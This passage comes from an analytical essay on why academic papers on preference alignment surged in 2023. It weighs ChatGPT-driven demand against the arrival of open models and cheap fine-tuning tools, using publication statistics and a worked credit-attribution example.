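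Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, likewise describe many language researchers as going through an "existential crisis" after ChatGPT's success. This motive does not fit either account neatly, because ChatGPT created it by making old problems look solved, not by offering researchers jobs. It explains why so many people were looking for a new subject in 2023, but not why some of them chose preferences.

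Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quanta Magazine about a graduate student who considered dropping out because "the real action" seemed to be in industry. The pull of companies would have taken that student out of academic research altogether. Julie Kallini, who started a doctorate in 2023, instead concentrated on the fundamentals of machine learning because she thought it unwise to specialize in "potentially fleeting trends".

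Ease was a common theme in the interviews by Gururaja and colleagues. Interviewees said that shared software had cut the time new students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. The researchers call this software "implicit funding" because it lets a group do work it would otherwise lack the resources for. It also makes work the software does not support relatively harder, since a group has to build its own tools. Several interviewees had done easy follow-up work early in their careers as a hedge against riskier projects.

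This fits how academics took up DPO once popular software included it. But the interviews were about language research in general, most took place before DPO appeared, and the sample left out junior students, who probably wrote many of the later papers. None of these studies asked people why they had written preference papers, so there is little direct evidence on whether jobs, tools or curiosity mattered most.

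### Who wrote the papers

In Movva and colleagues' collection of papers from January 2018 to early September 2023, companies' share fell in 2023. It should have risen if companies had led the surge by publishing the research themselves. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta accounted for 19.3% of the papers before 2023 and 13.0% in 2023, and Google's share fell by almost half. Papers with an academic author outnumbered those with a company author by 2.3 to 1 before 2023 and by 3.3 to 1 in 2023. Academics also predominated among the papers on open models that CSET examined.

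Movva and colleagues suggest that companies may have cut back on basic research or become more secretive because of competition, so the fall does not show that they had lost interest. Commercial demand could have led to fewer company papers and more academic ones. The universities that gained most were in China, Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The ten institutions with the largest gains raised their combined share from 9.1% to 16.4%, while the share of the ten leading American universities hardly changed.

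Newcomers to language processing made up half of first authors in 2023, up from 41% in 2022. About 43% of these newcomers had no earlier arXiv paper in any field, which suggests that many were students. The rest, roughly 28% of all first authors, had moved from another field, most often computer vision or machine learning. They tended to write about applying language models to their old subjects, while experienced authors wrote more about improving and testing the models. Newcomers may therefore account for a smaller share of the work on preferences than of first authors overall.

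Publication data can also suggest that researchers have changed topics when they have only changed conferences. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) separated the two for a group of language researchers. It found that their move to general machine learning conferences came mostly from sending papers on the same topics to different places, but their shift away from the main language conferences reflected a change of topics.

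The collection includes one direct measure of interest in preferences. Movva and colleagues used software to sort the papers into 40 topics, one of which was human feedback and interaction:

| Topic | Share before 2023 | Share in 2023 | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of ChatGPT and similar models | 0.9% | 7.2% | 7.8 times |
| Human feedback and interaction | 0.7% | 2.8% | 4.2 times |
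| Social implications | 0.9% | 3.2% | 3.7 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.9% | 6.6% | 3.5 times |
| Fine-tuning and adapting models to a subject | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.6 times |

About 180 papers on human feedback and interaction appeared in the first eight months of 2023, compared with about 70 in the previous five years. Fine-tuning is the most useful comparison because both topics depend on having a model's weights. Human feedback grew much faster, but the two should have grown at similar rates if LLaMA and LoRA were the whole explanation, so something specific to human feedback contributed. It could not have been Zephyr or UltraFeedback, which came later, and DPO had been out for only three months by the end of August.

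However, the topic is broader than preference alignment and includes research on how people use language systems, which ChatGPT would have encouraged anyway. The counts also include company papers. The table is good evidence that ChatGPT changed what people studied, but it does not separate the effect of the market from the effect of the publicity.

Companies also influenced academics by working with them. More than half of the industry papers had an academic co-author. These joint papers covered topics similar to those of company-only papers and different from those of purely academic papers. Movva and colleagues think this is natural, since many of the academic co-authors were doctoral students on internships. Companies could therefore influence what students researched without giving their universities grants.

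### Three ways to connect the causes

The origins of the tools allow three readings:

- **Demand caused the supply.** ChatGPT created a market, companies released weights and sold access to strong models to compete in it, and academics used what they released.
- **The supply was independent.** Researchers would have developed open models and cheap methods anyway, and these happened to arrive at about the same time as ChatGPT.
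- **Each needed the other.** Academics wrote many papers only when they both wanted to work on preferences and could afford to.

Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback are the best examples of commercial demand creating supply. LoRA, OPT, GPT-J and Anthropic's preference data are the best evidence against this, because they all came before ChatGPT. DPO and QLoRA fit fairly well with the view that supply developed independently, since academics invented both by building on earlier technical work. But DPO became influential through a model that combined Mistral's weights with UltraFeedback, so the most important episode in the supply explanation depended on products of the chatbot market.

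It would be hard to prove how much companies intended any of this. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) measured how much papers at a 2022 language conference relied on companies' models and data. It says that without evidence of intent, or of what would have happened otherwise, it is "exceedingly difficult to prove" that closer ties with companies are a takeover and not a useful collaboration.

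The shortage of papers before LLaMA fits the idea that neither cause was enough on its own. Academics already had cheap tools in 2022 but showed little interest in preferences until ChatGPT came out, and in the weeks after that they still lacked a strong open model.

### Why "what share did each cause?" has no single answer

Suppose that each research group writes one paper on preferences if it is interested in the topic and able to do the work. The number of papers is then

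papers = interested groups × share of groups that are able

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups are interested in preference alignment before ChatGPT and 10% of them are able to work on it. Afterwards, 400 are interested and 50% of them are able, so the number of groups both interested and able rises from 10 to 200. The pattern holds for any numbers that multiply in this way.

| What changes | Interested groups | Share able | Papers |
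|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Interest only | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Ability only | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Both | 400 | 50% | 200 |

The surge is 190 extra papers. Interest alone would have added 30 and ability alone 40. The other 120 appear only because both changed, so nobody can attribute them to one cause or the other.

One way to divide the credit between interest and ability is to imagine one rising before the other. If interest rises first, it adds 30 papers and the rise in ability then adds 160, so demand gets 16% of the credit. If ability rises first, it adds 40 papers and interest then adds 150, so demand gets 79%. The actual order of events doesn't settle which split is right, because some tools came before ChatGPT and others came after it.

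Another way to measure each cause is to remove it and count the papers lost. Without the extra interest there would be 50 papers, a loss of 150. Without the extra ability there would be 40, a loss of 160. The losses add up to 310 papers, more than the 190 to be explained, so the claims that demand caused 79% of the surge and that supply caused 84% could both be right.

Economists sometimes use the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Here it attributes 90 papers (47%) to demand and 100 (53%) to supply. The rule splits the factors' joint effect evenly by convention, so the result does not mean that academics would have written 90 fewer papers without commercial demand.

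It is even harder to divide the credit if ChatGPT also led to some of the tools. Suppose that without ChatGPT there would have been no Mistral 7B or UltraFeedback, and the share of groups able to do the work would have risen only from 10% to 20%. The 100 interested groups would then have written 20 papers, so ChatGPT would account for 180 of the 190 extra papers. Yet if ChatGPT had appeared and the tools had not improved, academics would have written only 40 papers.
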